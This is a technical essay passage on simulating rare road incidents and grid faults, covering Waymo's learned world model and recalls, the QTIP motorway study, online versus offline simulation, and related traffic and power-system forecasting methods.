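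Wang and colleagues did not test rare events. The change they studied was to a piece of software, which their simulator could run. A simulator of road incidents lacks this advantage, because engineers have to guess the rules that drivers follow when they meet a broken-down lorry. The result supports offline simulation most strongly where people know exactly what will change, such as a new signal plan or a planned lane closure with a fixed speed limit. Even then, drivers may respond in ways that the simulator does not predict.

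### Simulators learned from video

Some developers now train simulators on data instead of writing rules for them. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates what a car's sensors would record as it drives through an artificial scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate realistic interactive environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) along with camera images.

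Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions determine where the simulated car goes. Engineers can replay a recorded drive and test what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.
- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the time of day or the weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

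The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version produces longer scenes, such as a drive around a stopped vehicle on a freeway.

Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a fire, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but its recordings could hardly supply many scenes like these. Waymo says the system prepares its cars for such situations and sets a more rigorous safety benchmark. However, it does not report how often the cars fail in the generated scenes, whether training on them reduces failures on real roads, or how closely the generated movements match real ones.

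A learned simulator can produce realistic images in which things move incorrectly. Because it learns its dynamics from examples, it can fail on rare events for the same reasons as a data-driven forecaster. In an unfamiliar scene, it may produce something closer to what it has seen before.

Training on a broad range of videos may help, because floods and wrong-way drivers that are missing from Waymo's recordings may be common in a large video collection. GraphCast seems to have forecast the Dubai rainfall by learning from similar storms elsewhere, and a video model might likewise use footage of floods in other countries to learn how cars move through water. It could also combine familiar elements, such as an elephant and a San Francisco street, because an elephant probably moves much the same way there as anywhere else.

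Video leaves out much of what determines the outcome of a dangerous event. A camera above muddy water does not record the water's depth. Most videos don't include how hard the driver braked, the car's weight or the state of its tyres, so a model has to infer from incomplete evidence how a particular vehicle responds to its controls. People also tend to film and share dramatic events, so cars may seem to get stuck in floods more often than they do.

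Ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the model presumably learned how laser pulses return from Waymo's own recordings, which include few floods or tornadoes. It could therefore generate a convincing picture of floodwater with unrealistic distance measurements. A car that relies on both cameras and lidar would then be training on readings that never occur together.

How much this matters depends on the test. To check whether the car's software recognizes an elephant as an obstacle, engineers mainly need the elephant to look realistic. To check whether the car can stop in time, they also need the elephant's speed and the road's grip to be right. How deep a flood the car can cross safely depends almost entirely on the physics, so a rule-based simulation of water and tyres may be more trustworthy for that test than a realistic video.

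Waymo could test the dynamics on rare events that its cars recorded but that it kept out of training. The world model would receive the first few seconds of a recording and the car's later actions, then generate many possible continuations. If the other vehicles' true paths regularly fell outside the range of these continuations, the dynamics would be wrong or the range too narrow. In one of Waymo's demonstrations, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver before switching to generated images, but the company doesn't report comparing generated paths with recorded ones.

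### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Since then, Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with two kinds of situation on real roads. One is flooding. In May, Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covering 3,791 vehicles, to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. According to the report, the defect is that cars may slow but not stop for such a flood on faster roads.

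In this case the software detected the water but responded wrongly. A model can therefore do well on a recognition test and still fail when the real event occurs. To test the response, a simulation would have to score what the car does after it detects the water.

The other situation is a closed freeway lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 entries into construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. According to the report, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

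Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, prioritize them more appropriately and slow down when the car might be in one. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. But eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

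The second freeway recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal. The June update did not eliminate such incidents, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we can't tell whether it made them less frequent.

These recalls are not evidence against the world model, because there is no mention of simulation in the May and July reports and Waymo has not published which generated scenes its driving software trained on or faced in tests. The company showed a simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February, and one of its cars kept going towards floodwater on a 40 mph road in April. Both could have happened whether simulation helped a great deal, a little or not at all. Closed lanes are also not especially rare, so those failures may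 be unrelated to a lack of examples.

In both cases, Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from the situation. It used weather-related controls and map changes to avoid faster roads that might flood, and told NHTSA in May that it was still developing a final remedy. Avoidance requires forecasting where dangerous conditions may occur, but not a model that drives well in them. However, it can severely limit service. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. In November, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways, the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States.

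## Simulating an incident after it has begun: a motorway study

In the simulations of road incidents described so far, engineers chose the incidents in advance. Peled and colleagues instead developed a program, QTIP ("Quick simulation-based adaptation of Traffic model per Incident Parameters"), that simulates a vehicle breakdown after it occurs, then switches to a forecasting model fitted to the results. They described it in 2020, and the *Journal of Simulation* published the paper in 2022.

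### From distress signal to new forecast

QTIP can work with any type of forecasting model. In the main test it used the six-weight motorway model. The procedure has five steps:

1. On ordinary days, a model fitted to incident-free traffic makes the forecasts.
2. When a vehicle breaks down, its monitoring system sends a distress signal. The signal gives the location, but it may not be precise enough to identify the blocked lanes.
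3. QTIP keeps the known parameters fixed and starts many simulations at once, each with different values for the unknown ones. These are called what-if runs.
4. It fits a new model to the speeds in the what-if runs.
5. The new model takes over the forecasting for that incident.

Since a run takes at most 45 seconds, Peled and colleagues expect a new model in under a minute. This assumes that all the runs happen at once. On the single PC they used for their tests, 100 runs could take up to 75 minutes, by which time many breakdowns would be over.

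A new set of weights can help even when the readings are at least five minutes old and show no sign of the incident. Take a model with only one reading. In ordinary traffic, a reading of 95 km/h is followed five minutes later by about 95, so the weight is close to 1. If the same reading is followed by an average of 50 km/h in the what-if runs, the fitted weight is 50/95, or about 0.53. The new model then predicts 50 km/h from a reading that still looks normal. The breakdown causes concept shift, and the simulations provide examples of the new relation between readings and later speeds.

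That weight is right for only a few minutes. Once the readings have fallen to 50 km/h, a weight of 0.53 gives a forecast of 26 km/h, even if the traffic is still moving at 50. To cover the later minutes as well, a model needs examples from those minutes and a way to tell them from the earlier ones, such as the time since the breakdown.

QTIP could have skipped the fitting and used the average speed in the what-if runs as its forecast. But a fitted model still receives live readings, so its forecasts can change if the real queue grows faster than the simulated ones. *Integrating data-driven and simulation models to predict traffic state* (Shafiei, Mihăiţă and colleagues, 2021) takes the more direct approach for part of Sydney, using the simulation's output as the forecast.

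### The motorway and its 81 incidents

Peled and colleagues used the commercial microsimulator VISSIM to model an 11 km stretch of the Hillerød Motorway in Denmark. The Danish Road Directorate had measured flows, speeds and travel times there in June 2016. The researchers calibrated the simulator on one week of these data, using ordinary traffic between 7 and 8 in the morning.

In each incident, either one vehicle stops in any of the road's three lanes or two vehicles stop in one of six arrangements. These nine arrangements, three positions and three levels of demand combine to give the 81 scenarios. The researchers also varied the detail in the distress signal, so that QTIP had information about which lanes were blocked in only some cases.

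The same simulator produced all the traffic in the experiment:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Fitting the ordinary model | 150 without an incident |
| Standing in for real incidents | 5 for each scenario, or 405 in total |
| Fitting the adapted model | 100 what-if runs for each incident |

When the blocked lanes are unknown, the what-if runs have to cover several possible blockages. If QTIP divided 100 runs evenly among the nine arrangements, each would get only about 11.

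### How much the forecasts improved

The root mean square errors were:

| Model and conditions | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no incident | 4.8 km/h |
| Ordinary model, incident | 9.5 km/h |
| Adapted model, blocked lanes unknown | 8.9 km/h |
| Adapted model, blocked lanes known | 6.3 km/h |

An incident therefore roughly doubled the ordinary model's error. QTIP removed about two thirds of that increase when it was given the blocked lanes, but only about an eighth without that information, which a distress signal may not contain.

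Over the first six minutes of an incident, the adapted model reduced the error by an average of 28.7% across cases with known and unknown lanes. The average reduction calculated from the errors in the table is only 20% (34% with known lanes and 6% with unknown lanes). The difference may be because averaging percentages gives every scenario the same weight, however small its error. For example, if adaptation reduces the error from 4 to 2 km/h in one scenario and from 16 to 14.4 km/h in another, the average percentage reduction is 30%, but the average error falls by only 18%.

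The first six minutes also favour QTIP. For the first five, the ordinary model has no readings from after the breakdown, so any model given information about the incident should have an advantage. In practice, QTIP would lose up to a minute of this time while it ran its simulations. The result also provides little evidence about the recovery once the road is clear, and a 15-minute run would end before a half-hour blockage did.

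Peled and colleagues also tried neural networks and gradient boosting. Peled, Pereira and Azevedo (2020) summarise the same case study in *Modeling Environmental Impacts of Traffic Incidents in Real Time* and report that linear regression mostly gave the best adapted model. They suspect that the more complex models overfitted or were not well tuned. A simple model has an advantage with only 100 runs to learn from, but it may not be the best choice when training in advance on many thousands of runs.

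### Why adaptation sometimes made forecasts worse

In a few scenarios, the ordinary model did better than the adapted one. The two accounts of the study disagree about which ones, though there are plausible reasons for both versions. According to the summary, most of them combined low demand with precise information about the location, while the QTIP paper associates them with imprecise information.

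When demand is low, the open lanes may have enough room for all the traffic. The speed then hardly changes, so the ordinary model is already nearly right, and replacing it with a model fitted to fewer runs can only add error. The added error may look larger than it is when expressed as a percentage, because a rise from 4 to 5 km/h is a 25% increase.

Imprecise information causes a different problem. Suppose half of the possible blockages leave traffic moving at 90 km/h and the other half slow it to 40. A model adapted to all of them by minimising squared error predicts the mean, 65, and is off by 25 km/h either way. The ordinary model predicts 90, which is right for the mild blockages and 50 km/h too high for the severe ones. Adaptation lowers the root mean square error over both kinds from about 35 km/h to 25, but it makes every forecast for a mild blockage worse.

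A traffic controller could reduce this problem by looking at the spread of the what-if runs as well as the single forecast. A forecast of "either 90 or 40" would show that somebody should check a camera to see which lanes are blocked. QTIP could then refit the model to the runs with those lanes blocked, without new simulations.

With only five test runs per scenario, some of the apparent failures may also be due to chance. The averages over all 405 runs are more reliable than the result for any one scenario.

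### Making do with fewer runs

Peled and colleagues also tested a Bayesian version of the regression, which helped when there were few what-if runs. Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a range of weights that seem plausible before any runs have finished, and updates it with the results, whereas ordinary regression estimates the weights from the runs alone. The prior has less influence as more runs finish.

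The effect is easiest to see for a single number, the average slowdown that an incident causes. Suppose that the slowdown varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 km/h, and that earlier experience gives an estimate with a typical error of 10 km/h:

| What-if runs | Typical error from the runs alone | Typical error with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 km/h | 7.1 km/h |
| 25 | 4 km/h | 3.7 km/h |
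| 100 | 2 km/h | 1.96 km/h |

The prior reduces the error by 29% with four runs but makes almost no difference with 100. A Bayesian version is therefore most useful to an operator who has only a few processors or needs a forecast before most of the runs have finished.

However, a poor prior can make the forecast worse. A prior based on ordinary mornings pulls the forecast towards normal traffic when traffic is no longer normal. Simulations of similar incidents, run in advance, would be a better source. These offline simulations would supply the first estimate as soon as the distress signal arrived, and online simulation would then refine it.

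### A test without a simulation-to-reality gap

The "real" incidents came from the same simulator as QTIP's what-if runs, so both used the same rules for how drivers brake, merge and queue. The runs differed from the test incidents only in their random draws and in whatever the distress signal left out. On a real motorway there would also be a simulation-to-reality gap.

The reported errors allow a rough estimate of how large a gap QTIP could tolerate. Suppose the gap adds an error that is unrelated to the others, and the ordinary model's error remains 9.5 km/h. The adapted model loses its whole advantage when

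√(6.3² + gap²) = 9.5

which gives a gap of about 7.1 km/h if the blocked lanes are known. If they are unknown, 6.3 becomes 8.9 and the gap is only 3.3 km/h. A simulator could easily be off by that much around a broken-down lorry. But the slowdowns on a real road might also be more severe than the simulated ones, which would increase the ordinary model's error and leave QTIP more room for mistakes.

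The simulated distress signals were also probably better than real ones would be, because they came without delay and were never false. The monitoring systems that Peled and colleagues rely on are becoming more common in new cars, but an older car may send no signal when it breaks down.

### The missing comparison with offline training

Peled and colleagues compared QTIP with a model that received no indication that an incident had happened. The adapted model had two advantages: information about the incident and examples of what incidents do to traffic. A model trained in advance on simulated incidents, with the location and the blocked lanes as inputs, could have both without any simulation during the event.

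Peled and colleagues could easily have built such a model, although they reject offline simulation as impractical. Running each of the 81 scenarios 100 times, for 8,100 runs in all, would take one PC at most 4.2 days. They could have fitted a model to each scenario and stored all 81. For incidents in which the blocked lanes were unknown, they could have pooled the same runs to fit nine more models, one for each combination of position and demand. When a distress signal arrived, the program would only have had to look up the right model.

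These stored models would have been the same as the ones QTIP fitted, apart from random variation, because both would come from the same simulator with the same settings. In this case study, then, online simulation was unlikely to be more accurate than offline simulation, and it took a minute longer to provide a model.

According to the summary, the study also found that the 81 incidents fell into a few recognizable patterns of speed change, although each developed in its own way. A model trained on some incidents may forecast others quite well if they are similar enough, but simulating the particular incident may still improve the forecast if the remaining differences are large. The study did not measure whether the similarities or the differences matter more.

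Online simulation could outperform a stored set of models in conditions the set does not cover, such as an unusual level of demand or a second breakdown 20 minutes after the first. A fair test would draw incidents at random from continuous ranges of position, demand and timing, and compare an ordinary model, a model trained offline on simulated incidents, and QTIP. The last two would receive the same distress signal. If QTIP were clearly better than the offline model, the difference would measure what simulating the particular incident adds.

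### Later work by the same researchers and others

No one appears to have published a replication of QTIP or tested it on a real road. Several later studies, including two with researchers from the QTIP team, instead trained their models before an incident began.

Francisco Pereira, who worked on QTIP, also helped develop a forecaster that uses incident reports, described in *Incident congestion propagation prediction using incident reports* (Tygesen, Sharan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built one data set from simulated incidents and another from real traffic flows matched with incident reports. Models that used the reports did significantly better than leading models that did not. This confirms that the reports are useful, but it is not a comparison with online simulation.

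Fukuda, Uchida and colleagues (2020), in *Short‐term prediction of traffic flow under incident conditions*, had already tried the alternative that the QTIP study left out. They simulated traffic under many incidents and trained a neural network on the results, with features of the incident among its inputs. The network predicted traffic better than the standard types they compared it with.

Among work by members of the QTIP team, the closest to a test of offline training is a November 2026 study of a traffic-signal controller. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated traffic with random incidents, then kept its weights fixed. Every ten seconds, the controller uses the model to predict how queues would respond to different signal settings and chooses the settings with the best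 predicted result. They tested it on incidents absent from the training data.

In a simulation of 21 intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, the average travel time was 233 seconds with the new controller and 308 seconds with the best of the seven others. The new controller outperformed each of them in all 25 paired runs, both there and on an artificial grid of 16 intersections. A model trained in advance can therefore be useful in incidents that were not in its training data, without new simulations during the event.

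But on the grid, about two thirds of the controller's advantage over MaxPressure, a standard rule based on current queues, was present even without incidents. In ordinary traffic, the controller's travel time was 22 seconds shorter. Incidents added 15 seconds to its travel time and 27 to MaxPressure's, which widened the gap to 34 seconds.

Information about the incidents also mattered less for the controller than for QTIP. Withholding it raised travel time on the grid by only about 2 seconds and had no clear effect in Ingolstadt. The controller has a horizon of only 20 to 60 seconds and receives new measurements every ten seconds, so it can soon detect the queue from those measurements. QTIP forecasts five minutes ahead, and in that time a queue can form that no current reading shows. A model trained offline might therefore be good enough for signal control but still fail at QTIP's task.

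Nguyen and colleagues' experiment has some of the same weaknesses as QTIP's. All the traffic was simulated, and the controller received notice of each incident as soon as it began. The model's prediction errors also grew in lanes affected by an incident.

Real incident records could now provide a better test. Fan and colleagues have released a public data set that matches records of real incidents in time with traffic measurements, and they used it to train a forecaster. The forecaster estimates how strongly an incident affects each sensor, based partly on the distance by road and whether the sensor is upstream, and the estimated effect fades over time. To test QTIP on such data, researchers would have to build and calibrate a simulator of the roads, give it only what was known when each incident began, and compare its forecasts with the recorded speeds. The forecaster trained on past incidents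 would be the natural baseline, because it has no simulation-to-reality gap.

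## What online simulation costs and when it is worth the delay

The minute that QTIP needs covers only the simulations and the fitting of the new model. Peled and colleagues had already modelled and calibrated the road, and they left the automatic construction of such a model to future work. In practice, an operator also has to learn of the incident, estimate the traffic around it and act on the forecast. Online simulation is useful only if

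detection + state estimation + simulation + fitting + action < time for which the forecast stays useful

State estimation means working out the current traffic on the whole road from the available measurements.

Suppose a lorry blocks a lane for 30 minutes. Detection takes one minute, state estimation another, and action three, because drivers need time to reach a changed sign. Fitting takes five seconds. With 100 runs of 45 seconds each, the total depends on the number of machines:

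| Machines | Simulation | All stages | Time left before the lane clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 minutes | 80 minutes | None |
| 10 | 7.5 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| 100 | 45 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 24.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 45 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 24.2 minutes |

Parallel computing meets this deadline because the runs are independent. It does not shorten a single run, so using more than 100 machines would not reduce the delay further.

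A fault on a power grid leaves much less time. According to *Dynamic Security Analysis of Power Systems by a Sampling-Based Algorithm* (2018), emergency control has to act within several seconds, and one simulation of a small test grid with 39 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect) takes about 1.7 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of buses, simulating a grid with 1,000 would take about 43 seconds. Testing many responses in parallel would not help, because each simulation would still finish too late.

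A simpler model can sometimes meet such a deadline. *An Online Optimization Algorithm for Alleviating Contingencies in Transmission Networks* (2017) uses a linear model to relieve overloaded lines after another line fails. The algorithm takes about 80 milliseconds to adjust to the changed grid and about 20 milliseconds for each new set of generator outputs.

### How long to wait for a better forecast

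A forecast that arrives in time may still not be worth the wait. Suppose that throughout a 30-minute incident the ordinary model has an error of 9.5 km/h and the online model 6.3, as in the motorway study. Suppose also that a model trained in advance on simulated incidents has an error of 7.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the ordinary model makes the forecasts for the first d minutes and the online model takes over, the root mean square error for the whole incident is

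√((d × 9.5² + (30 − d) × 6.3²) / 30)

The online model's error is 6.4 km/h with a delay of one minute and 8.6 km/h with a delay of 20 minutes. It is more accurate than the offline model, which is trained in advance, only if it is ready within about 10 minutes. An operator who has both can use the offline model while waiting, which lowers the error for a 20-minute delay from 8.6 to 7.1 km/h.

Waiting for more runs has diminishing returns, because the random error of an average over n runs is proportional to 1/√n. If speeds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 km/h, ten machines reduce the error to 6.3 km/h after 45 seconds, 3.2 km/h after three minutes and 2.0 km/h after seven and a half minutes. It makes sense to issue a forecast after the first round and refine it later. Extra runs do not reduce the simulation-to-reality gap, so they stop being worth the wait sooner when that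 gap is large.

More runs also cannot make up for an unknown parameter. In the motorway study, the distress signal did not include the traffic demand, so QTIP simulated 70%, 100% and 130% of the measured level. If the measured level is 1,800 vehicles an hour and 1,200 an hour get past the lorry, the queue after half an hour contains 30, 300 or 570 vehicles, depending on which demand is correct. Extra runs make each figure more precise but do not narrow the range. Counting the vehicles that arrive would narrow it.

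### Estimating the traffic from a few sensors

Most traffic simulators need to know how many trips people make between each origin and each destination, which road sensors do not measure. In *Real-Time Predictive Control Strategy Optimization*, Gupta, Seshadri and colleagues (2019) modelled Singapore's expressways and main roads with 4,123 pairs of origins and destinations, but had real counts from only 325 sensors. Many sets of trips fit the same counts. If 100 vehicles pass a sensor before a fork, 80 may be going left and 20 right, or the reverse. If a lorry blocks the left branch, these two cases produce very different queues.

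A count can also be ambiguous on a single road. In the earlier example, where a lane's flow rises until density reaches 25 vehicles per kilometre and then falls, a flow of 1,000 vehicles an hour occurs both at a density of 12.5, when traffic moves freely, and at 75, in a queue. Dantsuji, Ngoduy and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid neural network for real-time OD demand calibration under disruptions*, therefore match their simulator to measured densities instead of counts. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) needs only counts, which are easier to obtain, and runs in nearly real time by splitting the calibration for Brussels into local problems. During an incident, such a method needs other sensors or earlier readings to establish whether a low count means light traffic or a jam.

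One way to choose between sets of trips that fit equally well is to prefer the one closest to normal. Dantsuji and colleagues minimize

average (measured density − simulated density)² + δ × average (estimated trips − usual trips)²

The number δ sets how much weight the usual trips get. On a day in Tokyo when traffic was far from normal, the mean squared error at the first detector was 8.4 with δ = 0, 4.0 with δ = 0.1 and 6.0 with δ = 1, so giving the usual trips some weight still helped.

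A disruption may change how people drive as well as how many of them travel. In the earlier blocked-lane example, 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive and 1,200 get past, but the simulator lets 1,400 past. It can reproduce the growing queue only if its arrival rate is set to 2,000. Once the lane reopens, the simulator then sends 200 vehicles an hour too many down the road. Dantsuji and colleagues' method could produce this error because it updates only the trips and keeps the drivers' settings fixed. Updating the settings too avoids this restriction, but then even more combinations of trips and settings fit the same measurements.

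### Idle computers, missed events and unchecked forecasts

Computers reserved for one road would be idle nearly all the time. The 11 km stretch in the motorway study had 220 recorded accidents in five years, an average of 44 a year. If simulating each accident occupied 100 machines for a minute, the machines would run for less than 0.01% of the year. Even if they updated the forecast for half an hour after every accident, they would run for only 22 hours a year.

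Sharing machines between many roads reduces the number needed. If each of the 14,687 incidents recorded in Alameda in 2023 took half an hour to simulate, an average of 0.84 simulations would be running at any time. If incidents were independent and equally likely at any hour, capacity for three simulations at once would be enough about 99% of the time. But crashes cluster in rush hours and storms, so demand would exceed that capacity when people most need forecasts.

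Online simulation cannot cover an incident that nobody reports. If QTIP detected only half of the incidents in the motorway study, its error over all of them would be 8.1 km/h instead of 6.3, and it would lose more than half of its advantage. The European Union requires an automatic emergency-call system in every new car, which should improve detection of crashes, but debris or a flooded lane may block traffic without a vehicle sending a signal.

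Operators also need time to judge the output. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), written for power-grid operators, stresses that a real-time assessment is a human judgement of the software's output, so operators must still make one when the software fails. A traffic controller with five minutes to act could hardly check 100 simulations by hand. A program could compare the simulated speeds for the last few minutes with the measured ones and withhold the forecast if they do not match. This would catch a blockage simulated in the wrong lane, but not an error that appears only when the queue reaches the next junction.

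### Traffic forecasts every five minutes

A simulator that runs on a fixed schedule keeps its computers busy and does not have to wait for an alarm. DynaMIT, a traffic forecasting system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works this way. In Gupta and colleagues' version, each five-minute cycle has three stages:

1. The program adjusts the trips and road settings to recent sensor data, then estimates the traffic on the whole network.
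2. It simulates the next 15 minutes under many different sets of tolls. Because drivers respond to published travel times, it repeats each simulation until the published times agree with the resulting ones.
3. It applies the best tolls and publishes the matching forecast.

On 120 processors, the average cycle took less than five minutes. The result could arrive five minutes into the 15-minute forecast, so the tolls for those first minutes came from the previous cycle. A new incident is also left out of the simulation until the next cycle begins. If every cycle takes the full five minutes, the first forecast to include an incident appears an average of 7.5 minutes after it occurs, and 10 minutes at worst.

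Unlike the QTIP study, this one compares live simulation with a plan made in advance. At the usual level of demand, live tolls reduced the average travel time by 6.7% compared with no tolls and by 9.1% compared with fixed tolls. The fixed tolls were worse than no tolls except when demand was 20% above normal, the level for which the researchers had optimized them. Even then, travel times were 4.0% shorter with live tolls. However, the advance plan had only one set of tolls, and a stored set for each level of demand would have been a stronger alternative.

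A second simulator generated the traffic in this test, and DynaMIT's travel times differed from that simulator's by 24% after calibration. Unlike the QTIP study, the test therefore included a mismatch between the forecasting model and the "real" traffic. The test did not include incidents.

*Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (Makinoshima, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the time each step took for a much larger network, with a million vehicles in Chicago. Calibrating the simulator on the previous half hour took 455 seconds, forecasting the next hour took 21 seconds, and finding tolls to relieve the busiest road took 728 seconds. Together these steps took 20 minutes, leaving 40 minutes to put the tolls into effect.

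The speed comes from a simulator that can simultaneously calculate how each of the 10,284 settings affects the mismatch with the measurements. Changing the settings one at a time would take 10,285 runs per adjustment, or more than four hours at roughly 1.5 seconds per run.

This system has not been tested on real traffic or on a sudden incident. The correlation between its forecasts and the synthetic counts that stood in for real ones was 0.69 an hour ahead, and flows were off by an average of 6.9 vehicles a minute on each road. Calibrating on the previous half hour would also hurt forecasts just after a crash, because five minutes in, 25 of those 30 minutes of data come from before the crash.

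### Why weather forecasts can afford the delay

Physics-based weather forecasts also run on a schedule, typically every six hours for the whole globe, so nobody has to detect a storm before the computers start. The storm also develops over days, so the delay uses up little of the forecast:

| System | Delay | Period covered | Share already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTIP on 100 machines, after detection | Under 1 minute | 15 minutes | Under 7% |
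| DynaMIT, including tolls | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Up to 33% |
| Chicago simulator, including tolls | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 33% |
| Weather forecast, assuming a 6-hour delay | 6 hours | 5 days | 5% |

Success in weather forecasting is weak evidence that online simulation will work for road incidents, because a weather service can spend hours on observations and computing and has dense measurements from before the storm.

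### Simulating grid faults before they happen

Power-grid operators cannot simulate a fault after it begins, so they simulate many possible faults in advance from the grid's current state. They call each possible fault or loss of equipment a contingency. The usual rule is that the grid must stay within its limits after losing any one component. If a simulation shows that a contingency would overload a line, operators can shift generation between power stations before anything fails.

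NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes. The Texas operator ERCOT runs its contingency analysis every five, according to *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024). More detailed simulations run less often or cover fewer cases:

- ERCOT assesses stability every 10 minutes, as Madam, in *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT*, explains. It has had a live tool for voltage stability since 2004, but added one for the swings just after a fault only in November 2024.
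- A tool presented by ESIG, an energy engineering group, models the electrical behaviour in finer detail and starts a new cycle every 30 to 60 minutes.
- PJM, an operator in the eastern United States, checks only a selected set of faults in real time, according to PS-Wiki's *Transient Stability Assessment*.

This approach takes the state of the grid from live measurements and the fault from a list written in advance. It would also suit roads. The motorway study had 27 possible blockages for each level of demand. Simulating each one ten times takes 270 runs, and a machine can finish six in five minutes, so 45 machines could update all the forecasts every five minutes. When a lorry broke down, a forecast based on recent traffic would be ready immediately. But such a system prepares operators only for the events on its list.

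Faster methods allow a longer list of faults. In *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2025) assessed random faults on a 32-bus model of the Israeli grid about 1,000 times more efficiently than direct simulation. They replaced step-by-step simulation with linear equations, reused calculations between faults and applied the cross-entropy method to find the dangerous cases.

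The linear equations are least reliable for the worst faults. The power flowing along a line depends on the sine of the difference in electrical angle between its ends, and the method replaces the sine with the angle. This overstates the flow by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the real flow falls while the linear estimate keeps rising, so the equations cannot show two parts of a grid losing synchronism. Almada and colleagues limit the method to small and moderate disturbances.

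### Training in advance and updating live

Dantsuji and colleagues' method combines offline training with online simulation. A neural network estimates the trips from the time and the latest sensor readings, and a traffic simulator calculates the resulting densities. Every five minutes, the program compares these with the measured densities and adjusts the network. The simulator cannot calculate how each trip affects the error, so the program uses a simple formula, which treats density as proportional to demand, to decide the direction of the adjustment. The same formula keeps the computation needed for offline training low.

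The researchers first tested the method on a small simulated road with one lane closed. The table gives the mean squared error at the most congested location, in (vehicles per kilometre)²:

| Training before the closure | Without live updates | With live updates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula only | 23.83 | 9.34 |
| Simple formula and one ordinary day in the simulator | 16.90 | 7.45 |

Live updates reduced the error by more than half in both cases, and better preparation helped with or without them. The simple formula does not account for traffic left over from earlier minutes, so a network trained only on that formula was poorly prepared for queues.

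They then trained the method on data from a Tokyo expressway in 2018 and tested it on 19 July 2021, the first day of special traffic measures for the Olympics. At five of the six detectors, live updates reduced the mean squared error by 79–93%. The two periods were three years apart and the pandemic began between them, so the result is better evidence that the method adapts to changed demand in general than that it adapts to the Olympic measures.

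The changed demand also lasted all day, which gave the method time to learn, whereas a half-hour breakdown would allow only six updates. In the lane-closure test, the method underestimated congestion as queues grew and overestimated it as they cleared. Dantsuji and colleagues report no run times, so it is unclear how large a network the method could handle in the five minutes between updates.

### Refining stored results

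An operator can take the first forecast from a stored library of simulations, then use measurements to judge which of its cases applies. In the earlier example, mild blockages leave traffic moving at 90 km/h, severe ones slow it to 40 km/h, and both are equally likely. Suppose real speeds vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 15 km/h. If the measured speed is 60 km/h, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the severe case from 50% to 75%, which improves the forecast without a new simulation.

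ERCOT uses a simpler combination for some of its transmission limits. Madam describes a table of limits calculated in advance, from which the software selects the one that matches the equipment now in service. A program can also store a formula instead of results. *Power System Simulation Using the Differential Transformation Method* (2018) derives an approximate solution of the grid's equations offline and leaves the starting state and grid settings as symbols. To simulate a fault, the program only has to substitute the current values.

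A model trained in advance can also identify where a live simulation needs detail. *Graph-Based Dynamic Activity Prediction for Real-Time Power System Applications* (2026) uses such a model to predict which parts of a grid will react strongly to a disturbance, so that the simulator can simplify the rest. This reduces computation, but if the model misses a part that reacts strongly, the simulation loses detail it needs.

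Surrogates replace the slow simulator. The Nashville surrogate could produce 100 forecasts in about five seconds on one processor core, but only after the traffic counts reflect the blockage.

### Reusing near-failures

Rare outcomes take an especially large amount of computation to simulate live because almost no run produces them. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) applies splitting to this problem in a simulated wireless network. The network fails if its delay stays above 100 milliseconds for five seconds.

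With a budget of five million time steps, plain simulation completes about 4,167 runs, so it cannot measure a failure probability below about 1 in 4,000. Splitting the path to failure into four stages makes it possible to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 100 million with the same budget. These estimates are rough, because stopping each stage after 20 successes gives a relative error of up to about 45%, by the paper's approximation.

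The saved states from just before a failure are also useful. Each time the delay first passed the threshold, the program simulated 25 continuations for each of up to nine possible responses. It then chose a response by weighing the chance of further deterioration against the cost. Having more responses to choose from often led to fewer failures.

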